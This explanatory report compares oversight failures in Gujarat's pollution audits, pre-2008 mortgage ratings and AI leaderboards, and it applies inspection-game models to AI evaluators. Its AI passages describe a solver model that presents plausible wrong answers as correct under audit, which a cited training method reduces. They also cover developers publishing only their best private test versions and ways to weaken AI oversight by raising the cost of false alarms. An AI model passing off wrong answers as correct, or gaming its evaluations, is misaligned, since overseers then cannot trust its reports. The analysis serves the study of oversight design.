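False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system, so better auditors joining it cannot explain the fall. A smaller comparison within firms, which uses backchecks to allow for real differences in pollution, found a difference in the same direction, but it wasn't statistically significant.

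Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, with most of the reduction in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of the highest readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the heaviest polluters made the cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of those against plants just above it.

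### What single audits leave open

The auditors' errors favored their clients, and did so less when pay and assignment changed. Faulty instruments would not explain this, because they would not have read low more often for auditors whom the plant had chosen and paid. Engineers would call payment by the client a coupling factor, because it made dozens of separate audit firms err in the same direction.

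The trial cannot show which part of the new system mattered most, because the researchers introduced it as a package. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, since the pollution that auditors reported rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without backchecks, for example, an auditor could keep the higher fee, or pass some of it back to the plant, and still not take the measurements.

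The evidence on joint misses has a larger gap, because each plant had only one auditor at a time. If three auditors had judged every plant and each had missed 65% of violations, all three would have missed 27% if their misses were independent and 65% if they were perfectly correlated. With the new system's miss rate of 14%, those figures would be 0.3% and 14%. A plant free to hire all three would presumably choose lenient ones, which would push the joint miss rate towards the upper figure, but the trial did not measure this.

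### Evidence from Italy and from carbon credits

Gujarat's regulator approved the changes in 2012 and issued a revised audit scheme in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the trial. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the trial, describes this expansion but gives no later measurement of accuracy, so it does not show whether the effect lasted. Duflo and colleagues warned that the effect might fade after two years, for instance if backcheckers began to collude with auditors.

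Italy made a similar change for town budgets. Until 2011, mayors could choose the auditors who checked their accounts. A national reform then introduced random assignment. According to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*, each town switched only when its current auditor's term expired, while the rest of the reform took effect everywhere at once. Researchers could therefore compare towns that had switched with towns that had not.

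*From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli 2022) found that towns with randomly assigned auditors ran larger budget surpluses and repaid more debt, mainly because they became better able to raise taxes. The study comes closer than the Gujarat trial to isolating the effect of assignment. The improvement was largest where the risk of capture had been highest, as one would expect if the old auditors had been protecting mayors. It was also larger where auditors had more expertise, so random assignment may lose some of its benefit when it replaces an expert auditor with a less expert one.

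Neither study had several overseers judging the same case. Carbon offsets, the credits companies buy to compensate for their emissions, come closer because both an auditor and a registry review each project. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets Integrity Failures in the VCM* (2025) reports on a study by Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles of 95 projects on Verra, the largest registry, that earlier research had found to be seriously over-credited. Of the Verra-approved auditors still active in December 2024, 64% had been involved with these projects.

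So the errors extended beyond a few bad firms, but the 64% figure is a poor measure of how often auditors fail. If 5% of all projects were over-credited and each auditor had checked 20 projects, 64% of auditors would have checked at least one over-credited project by chance alone. In Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects study finds* (2025), Giles explains the errors by saying that the developer, the auditor, the registry and the buyer "all benefit when there are more credits". She also counted more than 100 judgements in a single audit, which creates many opportunities for both bias and honest error.

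Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* replies that payment by the client is normal in regulated industries and does not prevent auditors from acting independently. But client payment was also normal in Gujarat's original system, so being normal does not show that it leaves auditors independent. However, Coglianese and Giles had no comparison group of projects with independently assigned auditors, so their study can't show how much of the over-crediting came from clients paying their auditors.

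### The inspection game

The inspection game is the simplest model in which an inspector and a rule-breaker respond to each other. The rule-breaker gains g if a violation goes unseen and loses f if the inspector catches it. The inspector loses c on each check and gains r, which is more than c, from each catch. If the inspector never checked, everyone would break the rule, so checking would become worthwhile. But constant checking would stop all violations and leave the inspector with nothing to gain from it. In equilibrium, both sides therefore choose at random, each at a rate that gives the other no reason to change.

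If the inspector checks with probability p, the violator is indifferent when

(1 − p)g − pf = 0, which gives p = g/(g + f).

If violations occur with probability v, the inspector is indifferent when

vr − c = 0, which gives v = c/r.

Suppose that g is 30, f is 90, c is 2 and r is 20. The inspector checks 25% of cases, and violations occur in 10%. If legislators raise the penalty f to 210, the inspector checks only 12.5% of cases, and the violation rate stays at 10%. The higher penalty makes people more careful at first, but the inspector then finds fewer violations and cuts back on checks until breaking the rule is as attractive as before. Undetected violations rise from 7.5% of cases to 8.75%. Doubling the inspector's reward r to 40 instead halves the violation rate to 5%.

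Adding inspectors can also fail to improve detection. Suppose that three inspectors check independently, that each earns 20 for a catch, and that the penalty is 90. In the equilibrium where all three behave alike, each checks only about 9% of cases, so together they detect as much as one inspector who checks 25%. A single inspector misses 75% of violations, so a beta-factor model with beta set to zero would predict that all three miss 42%. In the game, all three still miss 75%, because each checks less when the others are there, even though they have no shared cause of failure. If the inspectors who made a catch had to split a single reward, the violation rate would rise slightly, to 11%.

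The result about penalties depends on the inspector being free to inspect less often. If the inspector announces a 20% inspection rate and keeps to it, the size of the penalty affects whether people break the rule. Someone facing a penalty of 90 expects to gain 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 90 = 6 from breaking the rule and does so, while someone facing a penalty of 210 expects to lose 18 and obeys. Gujarat's public 20% backcheck rate was a commitment of this kind, aimed at auditors.

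The result also fails when inspectors have limited capacity. An inspector who can check at most 20% of cases can't reach the 25% needed when the penalty is 90, so everyone breaks the rule. Raising the penalty to 210 lowers the necessary rate to one the inspector can meet, and violations fall to 10%. Penalties would also matter if inspectors kept a share of the fines, since r would then rise with f.

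The model assumes that the inspector gains from catching a violation. Under Gujarat's original system, an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client, so r was probably negative. The model then predicts that auditors would not check at all, which is consistent with audits priced below the cost of their measurements.

More government checks are not necessarily a good substitute. The same researchers tested more frequent official inspections in Gujarat. In their grant report, published on Grantome, they call the resulting improvements costly, because the regulator had to inspect and threaten many extra plants to get a few to clean up.

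### Rewarding vigilance in AI oversight

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) applies similar reasoning to regulatory markets, a proposal in which governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from them. The paper compares two ways for a government to reward these regulators. A *bounty* pays only when a regulator catches an unsafe company. A *vigilant incentive* always pays, but the government takes the money back if the regulator misses unsafe conduct it should have caught.

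In the main example, good testing costs a regulator 1 and detects 60% of unsafe conduct, while poor testing costs nothing and detects none. The government pays 1.2. The table shows a regulator's average earnings.

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, good testing | Bounty, poor testing | Vigilant, good testing | Vigilant, poor testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if testing is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
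| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The first row matters most. Good testing makes companies behave safely, so a regulator paid by bounty has nothing to catch and loses money by testing well. The vigilant incentive makes good testing worthwhile as long as the payment exceeds the extra cost of testing well, but it works only when companies respond to testing. If companies are always safe, regulators can earn more by becoming complacent, and if companies are always unsafe, good testing loses money. Bova and colleagues regard the second case as partly an advantage, since regulators would not slow down companies they can't deter, but it would be a serious weakness if those companies were the most dangerous.

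Gujarat's accuracy bonus was closer to the vigilant incentive than to a bounty, because an auditor could earn it at a clean plant as well as a dirty one. The backchecks provided a way to discover what the auditor missed, which the vigilant incentive also needs. For AI, the government would have to be able to test advanced systems independently. Bova and colleagues' model also assumes that companies see how much effort a regulator makes before they decide how safe to be. It leaves out capture and collusion, and they acknowledge that a company with enough at stake might offer regulators more than the government does.

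Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, use an inspection game to train AI models. One model, the solver, writes code, and another, the auditor, decides whether to challenge it. The solver keeps its gain from a plausible but wrong answer even when the auditor catches it, so the checking rate is the gain divided by the penalty. With the earlier numbers that is 30/90, or 33%, where the standard game gives 25%. If the auditor also loses an amount a for challenging a correct answer, the violation rate becomes

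v = (c + a)/(r + a).

With c at 2, r at 20 and a at 5, violations rise from 10% to 28%. If the same holds for human evaluators, a developer that can make false alarms expensive, for instance by threatening to sue, could weaken oversight without bribing anyone.

Agarwal and colleagues also show that the equilibrium is generally not stable, so the two models' behaviour may not settle there. They address this by changing the rewards throughout training. In experiments with a small language model, this reduced wrong answers presented as correct by up to 52%. *Alignment as Equilibrium Design*, a forum post about the work, lists added computation and complexity as the main drawbacks. The method also requires a designer who can observe outcomes and repeatedly reset the rewards. A legislature can't revise its penalties that often, so the theory is more relevant to institutions than the experimental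 result.

### Who would assign AI auditors

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) surveyed audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection and drew lessons for AI. They concluded that auditors need to be selected and paid independently, and that they need access, clear standards and published results. But according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers under the FRONTIER Act, a US federal bill introduced in July 2026, and under a pilot scheme that Connecticut has enacted.

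The essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money by underestimating it. In the inspection game, a loss of m for each missed violation changes the violation rate to c/(r + m). With m at 20 and the other numbers unchanged, the rate falls from 10% to 5%. The insurer loses money only if someone can trace the harm to the developer and the policy covers it. An insurer whose liability is capped has little reason to look for flaws that could cause losses far above the cap. Insurers that rely on the same risk model could also miss the same flaw.

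In a closer equivalent of Gujarat's system, developers would pay into a central fund, and an oversight board would use it to pay evaluators it assigned at random. This requires a pool of evaluators who can do each other's work. Gujarat had standard procedures, numerical limits and, in the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms. Far fewer organisations can test an advanced AI model for dangerous abilities, and they often specialise. Vannutelli's result on expertise suggests that the loss of knowledge from random assignment could then outweigh the gain in independence. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn about a client. Backchecks would also require developers to give a second evaluator the same access to the same version of the model.

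A central board would remove one shared cause of failure but introduce another, because anyone who captured the board could influence every evaluator. In the constructed example with three overseers, the joint miss rate at a mean gain of 30 was 0.375 with one shared channel and 0.060 with three separate ones. If the board became the shared channel and cost twice as much to influence as the old one, the rate would be 0.145. Having different bodies appoint different evaluators might therefore be better.

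### Predicting the reform

The audit reports alone would have misled an analyst. Under the original system, they showed about 15% of readings above the limit, when the true figure was about 44%. Nobody could calculate a miss rate without independent measurements. But there were other warning signs. Audits were too cheap, and regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers beforehand that the system produced unreliable information.

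Backchecks imply that auditors missed 65% of violations under the original system and 14% under the new one, which used many of the same audit firms. Even with a perfect record of past misses, a stochastic model would have predicted that the 65% rate would continue. Because the experiment assigned plants to the new system at random, it gives much stronger evidence that errors responded to incentives than the sequence of events in the Korean cable case does. However, the evidence is about individual auditors' errors, so any conclusion about joint misses is an inference.

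An inspection game would have predicted the direction of the change, since the reform made accurate reports profitable and false ones risky, but it would have predicted the size less accurately. If auditors never really check, the simple game predicts that every plant will break the rules, yet more than half the readings were within the limits. The regulator's own inspections may explain some of this compliance, since the regulator had cut off utilities to about 10% of the plants in the year before the trial. A useful forecast would have needed a miss rate measured by backchecks and an estimate of what auditors stood to gain or lose by reporting honestly.

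## US mortgage default models before the 2008 crisis

Incentives in US mortgage lending changed gradually, and nobody planned the change as researchers did for auditors in Gujarat. Meanwhile, rating agencies and investors kept relying on statistical models fitted to older loans. Researchers can measure how wrong such a model became because there are records of which loans later defaulted.

A lender can keep a mortgage or sell it for securitisation, in which a financial firm pools thousands of loans and sells investors claims on the repayments. Lenders were supposed to vet the borrowers, credit rating agencies graded the securities, and the specialist investors who bought the riskier claims had good reason to inspect the loans. Before 2008 all these checks let bad loans through, so the case is a kind of joint miss. But the default models predicted defaults on loans and securities, not failures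 of oversight.

### A model fitted to 1997–2000

*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) studied about 2.9 million securitised subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) issued between 1997 and 2006. Over that decade, the share of new subprime loans that lenders sold for securitisation rose from about 30% to almost 85%.

One study fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning characteristics into a probability, to 267,511 loans from 1997 to 2000. Lenders sold an average of about 35% of loans in that period. The inputs were the borrower's credit score, the loan's size relative to the home's value, the interest rate, the loan type and whether the borrower had documented their income and assets. The study then used the formula, without refitting it, to predict how many later loans would default within two years.

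| Year of issue | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Share of defaults not predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 25% |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 33% |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 42% |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 56% |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 70% |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 77% |

Borrowers appeared to be getting safer. Their average credit score rose from 611 in 2001 to 637 in 2003, and the predicted default rate fell by almost half.

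The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores, large loans relative to the home's value, or little documentation. Even when Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year, it underpredicted defaults on 2006 loans by 20 percentage points for borrowers with little documentation and by 10 points for those with full documentation.

They also tested the method on years when lenders' incentives had barely changed. For loans with little documentation issued in 1999 and 2000, a model fitted to the preceding years was wrong by less than one percentage point, and the error was not statistically significant.

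### Why lenders stopped checking

Rajan and colleagues distinguish hard information, such as a credit score, from soft information, which a lender can learn but cannot prove to anyone else. For example, a loan officer might learn in an interview that an applicant is likely to lose their job. An investor who buys the loan sees only the hard information and the interest rate.

Suppose that one in ten applicants with a certain credit score will default, that each default costs the loan's holder $20,000, and that a $500 interview would identify the applicants who will default. An interview saves the lender an average of 0.1 × 20,000 = $2,000 on a loan it keeps and nothing on a loan it sells. If the lender sells 35% of its loans and can't choose which, an interview is worth 0.65 × 2,000 = $1,300, so the lender continues interviewing. If it sells 85%, an interview is worth only $300, so it stops.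 The default rate among borrowers with that score then rises from zero to 10%, although their records look the same as before.

A formula for predicting mortgage defaults can fail even when nobody is deceived. In Rajan and colleagues' theoretical model, investors pay less for loans because they expect lenders to stop checking borrowers. A formula fitted to older loans still fails, because it describes borrowers whom lenders had interviewed. In the version published in 2015, Rajan and colleagues come closer to describing strategic behaviour, writing that lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the reported characteristics even when unreported ones were worse.

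Soft information leaves no record, so the evidence that lenders stopped collecting it is indirect. In 1997, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained only 3% of the variation in interest rates, which suggests that lenders were also using other information. By 2006, the scores and ratios explained 50%. The range of interest rates offered to borrowers with the same score also narrowed, especially at low scores. If cheaper funding had simply led lenders to accept riskier borrowers, that range should have widened.

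Rajan and colleagues could not compare lenders who sold most of their loans with lenders who kept them, because their data did not show how many loans each lender sold. They cite a study by Keys and colleagues that comes closer to this comparison. It found that, among loans with similar recorded risks, those more likely to be securitised defaulted more often.

### The correlation assumption

Mortgage securities come in layers called tranches. Losses fall first on the lowest tranche and reach the top one, usually rated AAA, only after wiping out the tranches below it. From about 2000, banks bought middle tranches, often rated BBB, from many mortgage securities and pooled them in a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), which had its own AAA tranche. That AAA tranche was safe only if the BBB tranches in the pool were unlikely to default together.

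The agencies estimated this with a correlation parameter, ρ. In the simplest version of their models, each security has a hidden strength

√ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z,

and defaults if its strength falls below a threshold set by its rating. M is a random factor common to all the securities, such as the state of the housing market, and Z is a separate random factor for each security. If ρ is zero, the defaults are independent. If ρ is one, securities with the same rating all default together. The parameter therefore does the same job as beta, although a bad value of M only makes every default more likely and does not guarantee any of them.

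*The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) reconstructs how the rating agencies chose the correlation from technical documents and 87 interviews with market participants. Standard & Poor's (S&P) used 0.3 for securities backed by the same type of loan, and Moody's used roughly the same. In about 2006, some specialists at one agency made a rough calculation from the underlying mortgages and got about 0.8. They never wrote it up because CDOs of mortgage securities were not their responsibility.

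The value of ρ greatly affects the chance of many securities defaulting together. S&P assumed that a BBB mortgage security had a 0.488% chance of defaulting within three years. At that rate, the simple model gives a chance of about 3 in 10,000 that more than a fifth of a large pool of such securities will default if ρ is 0.3, and about 68 in 10,000 if ρ is 0.8.

The table compares S&P's assumptions in June 2006 with the share of subprime mortgage securities issued from 2005 to 2007 that had defaulted by July 2009.

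| Rating | Assumed three-year default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |

The AAA tranches of ordinary mortgage securities mostly survived, though they defaulted 12 times as often as S&P had assumed. CDOs built from the BBB tranches did far worse. By 2009, about 30% of CDOs of this general type issued in 2005 and more than 80% of those issued in 2007 had experienced an event of default. This usually meant that the assets were no longer worth enough to cover the tranches originally rated AAA.

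The agencies do not seem to have chosen 0.3 to please issuers. MacKenzie found that S&P had already been using it for companies in the same industry, where some analysts thought it too cautious. When S&P first applied it to CDOs of mortgage and other asset-backed securities in 2001, subprime mortgages made up only 30% to 40% of a typical pool. Estimating the figure from losses on past mortgage pools would have given 0.06.

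The agencies' division of labour made the problem worse. One group rated mortgage securities and gave them credit for spreading risk across many homes and regions. Another took those ratings as given and gave the CDO credit for spreading risk across many securities, even though all the securities depended on the same national housing market. When a CDO instead contained tranches of corporate CDOs, one group handled both levels and analysed all the underlying debts together.

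### How issuers and agencies used the models

Banks learned to profit from the assumed correlation of 0.3 by buying BBB tranches, repackaging them into CDOs rated mostly AAA, and selling those at a higher price. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that a correlation of 0.5 would have made these CDOs unprofitable. By 2005–06, CDOs were buying about 90% of newly issued BBB tranches of subprime securities, displacing the specialist investors who had traditionally inspected the loans. Some CDO managers complained about the quality of the securities but kept buying them because they needed to fill their pools. A correlation of 0.3 was reasonable for the mixed pools of 2001, but its use helped create pools for which it was badly wrong.

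Agencies also departed from their models in the issuers' favour. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 CDOs and found that one leading agency often allowed a larger AAA tranche than its main model justified. The adjustments were biggest where the model allowed the least AAA, and CDOs with bigger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. A 2009 draft reported that 91.2% of AAA notes met only the agency's standard for AA.

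The best evidence that incentives influenced the inputs comes from two departments of one agency. *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compares the assumptions of the department that issued new ratings with those of the surveillance department, which monitored existing ratings and had different financial incentives. The ratings department made more favourable assumptions, and the CDOs for which it did so were more likely to be downgraded later.

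It is less clear how much harm came from rating shopping, in which an issuer approaches several agencies and uses the most generous rating. Benmelech and Dlugosz, in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, call their evidence suggestive. As Ichimura (2009) explains in a discussion of the paper, tranches rated by only one agency, particularly S&P, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, and were downgraded more severely. One would expect this if a single rating meant that the other agencies had been stricter.

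*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. Rating shopping alone can't explain this. Agencies may also have engaged in catering, which means loosening their standards to match a competitor's. If so, the second rating was a poor safeguard, because a lenient first rating made a lenient second one more likely. Investors nevertheless paid extra for securities with two ratings.

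Rating agencies had little commercial reason to fix their models. *Anticipating market model failure* (Whitmore 2014) cites testimony to the US Congress that S&P's residential mortgage group already had 92% of the market and that "improving the model would not add to S&P's revenues". In November 2007, after the market had collapsed, S&P raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%.

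Falling standards at the rating agencies probably explain only a small part of the losses on ordinary mortgage securities. MacKenzie cites an estimate that, for loans of equal risk, the share of a mortgage security rated below AAA fell by about a fifth between mid-2005 and mid-2007. That would shrink the cushion protecting the AAA tranche from about 24% of the security to 19%, a modest change compared with default rates a hundred times higher than expected.

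### Falling house prices as a common shock

The main rival explanation is that US house prices fell nationwide for the first time since the Great Depression, and that the models failed because such events are rare. Kojucharov, Martin and colleagues (2008) modeled the subprime market this way. In their model, loans suffer both individual shocks and a common one, and investors have to infer from past defaults how important the common shock is. Investors see low and stable default rates from 2002 to 2005 and conclude that it matters little. When defaults surge in late 2006, they abandon that belief and the market collapses. In engineering terms, investors estimated beta from a few quiet years and got too low a value.

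With the default probability that S&P assumed for each BBB security, a stochastic model can accommodate a crash on this scale only if the correlation, ρ, is high enough. In a large pool of these securities, the chance that at least 56% default is about one in 2.7 million if ρ is 0.3 and about one in 660 if ρ is 0.8. The calculation can't show which input was wrong, though, since S&P's default probability could instead have been far too low.

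For the mortgages themselves, Rajan and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. They refitted the default model each year, then added the actual change in state house prices over the two years after each loan. The figures are the percentage points by which the model underpredicted defaults.

| Model | 2005 loans | 2006 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to loans from 1997–2000 | 14.7 | 25.5 |
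| Refitted with all loans up to the previous year | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Refitted, with actual house prices added | 4.9 | 6.1 |

For 2006 loans, adding house prices removes 9 of the original 25.5 points, or about a third. Weaker vetting could account for at most the remaining two thirds, which would also include the effects of rising unemployment and other economic changes. The 10.4 points that refitting removes are especially hard to assign to a cause, because newer data reflect every kind of change at once. Some defaults probably required both a borrower the lender had not checked and a fall in the house's value.

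Two other results suggest that falling prices do not fully explain the model's errors. The national house price index did not fall below its level of two years earlier until August 2007, so prices nationwide had not fallen over the first two years of loans made in 2004 or before. The model still missed more than half of the defaults on 2004 loans. Loans with full documentation and loans with little were concentrated in largely the same areas, so local house prices can't easily explain why the errors were so much larger for one group.

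House prices also depended partly on the lenders' behaviour. MacKenzie notes that easy funding from securitisation contributed to the housing bubble, so the seemingly external shock resulted partly from the same incentives.

Models of this kind also fail when securitisation is not the cause. *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) tested logistic regression and machine-learning methods on records of millions of mortgages issued between 2004 and 2016. Both quickly became inaccurate when applied to loans from other years, even after 2008, when the kind of securitisation that Rajan and colleagues studied had almost disappeared. Kiefer and Mayock attribute the failures to changes in the economy, which alter how a borrower's characteristics at the time of the loan relate to their later finances. This weakens the case for blaming lenders' incentives for all of the earlier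 error, but it doesn't explain why the error was concentrated among the borrowers about whom soft information was most useful.

### The Lucas critique and AI oversight

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned against forecasting from a relationship estimated under different incentives, a warning now known as the Lucas critique. A credit score of 620 indicated a different default risk depending on whether the lender had also interviewed the borrower. The beta fitted to the three constructed overseers failed for the same reason once the developer had more to gain.

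Rajan and colleagues argue that more data may make the problem worse, because a longer history mixes periods with different incentives. Kiefer and Mayock found that logistic regression was generally more stable when fitted to loans from a mixture of economic conditions, but that this did little for the machine-learning method they tested. Both can be true. A long history helps if it contains the conditions that are coming, such as a recession, but no earlier period contained a subprime market in which lenders sold 85% of their loans.

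In AI, the closest parallel to the lenders would be a developer that stops running tests whose results no overseer asks to see. It would then have no unfavourable results from those tests to withhold.

The parallel is weaker in other respects. A lender that sold a mortgage passed on nearly all the risk, whereas a developer usually keeps its model and would bear some of the harm from a flaw. Lenders could not hide defaults for long, since investors see missed payments within months, but a flaw in an AI model may stay undiscovered for years. There are also far fewer advanced AI models than mortgages, so nobody could refit a model of joint misses every year, as Rajan and colleagues did with their default model.

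Mortgage defaults also caused further defaults. Banks that wrote down their mortgage securities cut lending, which left borrowers unable to refinance and contributed to unemployment. Some of the correlation that the agencies missed therefore arose during the crisis. An overseer that misses a flaw does not normally cause other overseers to miss flaws in this way.

### What a forecaster could have known

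By the end of 2005, an analyst could have compared predictions with two years of outcomes for loans issued up to 2003. The share of defaults that the model failed to predict had risen from 25% to 42%, which was a clear warning. But the actual default rate had fallen from 16.0% to 11.9%, which would have reassured anyone who watched only that rate. The mortgage securities had too few past defaults to estimate a correlation reliably, and the agency kept the calculation that gave 0.8 internal.

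The evidence that the failures responded to incentives is strong for the ratings department's assumptions and fairly strong for lenders' vetting. It is weak for the original choice of 0.3, which habit explains well enough, though issuers could take advantage of that number without influencing it.

A game-theoretic model of lenders and investors would have predicted that defaults would rise, and among which borrowers, but not by how much. Rajan and colleagues published such a model after the losses had begun, so it was not a forecast. But Gorton and Pennacchi had shown in 1995 that a bank vets loans less carefully as its own share of them shrinks. In the 1890s, many companies that sold bonds backed by farm mortgages had failed, partly because agents paid by commission approved too many loans. Whitmore recommends treating competitive pressure as a warning that people will adopt new strategies,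 without trying to predict which ones.

An attacker–defender model would have suited only a small part of this market. Most lenders and banks had nothing to gain from defaults, but some hedge funds bet against subprime mortgages and influenced which securities went into certain CDOs. These funds had an incentive to suggest securities that were weaker than their ratings implied.

A more pessimistic stochastic model might have prevented much of the damage without any game theory, since a correlation of 0.5 would have made CDOs of BBB tranches unprofitable. But any agency that adopted such a model alone would have risked losing business, because issuers chose who rated their securities. *Debt correlations in the wake of the financial crisis* (Nickerson and Griffin, 2017) found that even after the crisis, agencies had raised the assumed correlation between defaults only from 0.01 to 0.03 for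 CDOs backed by corporate loans, compared with the paper's own estimate of 0.12. This correlation is a different measure from ρ.

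## Selective reporting of AI test results

An AI developer can enter many versions of a model in a single test and publish only the best score, much as issuers of mortgage securities could shop for ratings. The best-documented case involves Arena, a public ranking of AI models then known as Chatbot Arena. A visitor to the site types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of their contests.

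Arena measures which models users prefer, not whether a model is dangerous, so a flattering score there is not a joint miss. The case is still useful because outsiders were able to count the private tests.

### Private versions on a public leaderboard

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected 5,800 contests from the site in early 2025 and traced the anonymous models in them to their developers. In March, just before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 private versions in the main ranking and another 16 in a separate ranking for models that handle images. Google had ten private versions in the main ranking between January and March, and academic laboratories had none. The paper's conference abstract adds that the developer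 with 27 versions made one public, in second place.

Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its models in the ranking. They began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in fewer contests than competing models.

Singh and colleagues' simulation of the benefit of testing several versions is the weakest part of their study. It gave each version a random score around 1,200 and recorded the highest, but the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Their live experiment gives more reliable numbers. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Each score had a margin of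 error of roughly 20 points, so chance easily explains the gap between the identical copies, and a developer that can discard the lower score benefits from that chance.

LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. By its own analysis, luck adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and the effect shrinks as new votes arrive. LMArena also promised to state explicitly in a future policy that all developers may test several versions, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear.

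A technical note from the operator, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes the stronger objection that the simulation combined two effects: picking a version that got lucky and picking one that users actually prefer. Only luck makes the score wrong, and helping developers find their best version is part of a benchmark's purpose. This objection is fair if the public then gets the version that earned the score, which did not happen with Llama 4. Willison (2025) quotes the operator's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operator then added the version that Meta had released for download.

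### What has changed since

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several private versions. Arena sends them the results privately, and they may withdraw a version before its score settles. If they later release a version they tested, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The policy addresses the Llama 4 problem by requiring a developer that wants a score published at an early release to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release.

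Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by permanently publishing every result, including those of private versions, and setting a public limit on private tests, such as three at a time. Arena has not adopted the first proposal, so readers still can't see how many versions lost.

By June 2026, Arena's paid evaluation service was bringing in $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). If much of that comes from the developers Arena ranks, it has a motive to please them, as auditors in Gujarat had a motive to please the plants that chose and paid them.

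Private testing also lets developers see what users ask. Singh and colleagues found that entering three versions instead of one raised the share of prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. When they trained a model mostly on Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that this test has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to the live ranking.

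### The best of 27

Suppose that 27 versions are equally good and that their measured scores differ only by chance. Any one version has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard deviations above the average. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is

1 − 0.977²⁷ = 0.46,

and the best score is, on average, 2.0 standard deviations too high. The gain grows slowly with the number of versions. It is 0.6 standard deviations for two versions, 1.5 for ten and 2.2 for 50.

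LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 versions implies a standard deviation of about 5 points after 3,000 votes. The best of 27 versions would gain about 10 points by chance. After 1,000 votes, the minimum under the current policy, it would gain about 17, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes. A 17-point lead means winning only 52% of contests, but the two identical Cohere copies were also 17 points apart, and four models ranked between them. Luck alone therefore can't produce a gain close to 100 points, but it can change a model's rank.

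New votes dilute the gain. If a score is based on 3,000 votes from before release, adding 2,000 new ones reduces a 10-point gain to 6 points. Discarding the old votes would remove the gain.

On a test with fixed questions, versions of one model tend to get the same questions wrong, so picking the best version raises the reported score less than it would if their scores were independent. If the scores have a correlation of r, the average gain is multiplied by √(1 − r). In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) measured this correlation for five versions of a small model. It was 0.46 when they treated the individual questions as a random sample and 0.92 when they treated the subjects of the largest test as one. Picking the best of 27 versions would raise the score by an average of about 1.5 standard deviations in the first case and 0.6 in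 the second. Yang and Chen also examined 394 cases in which one model ranked just above another on a different leaderboard. In 391 of them, the lead was not statistically significant, even before adjusting for hidden versions.

Keeping the test questions secret is only a partial remedy. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six developers, 51 groups of consumers and 13 benchmarks. Each developer published its best score so far, so published scores never fell. Withholding the benchmarks' contents brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further away on a few. Dave and colleagues treat such results as hypotheses to test.

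### How selection reaches several evaluators

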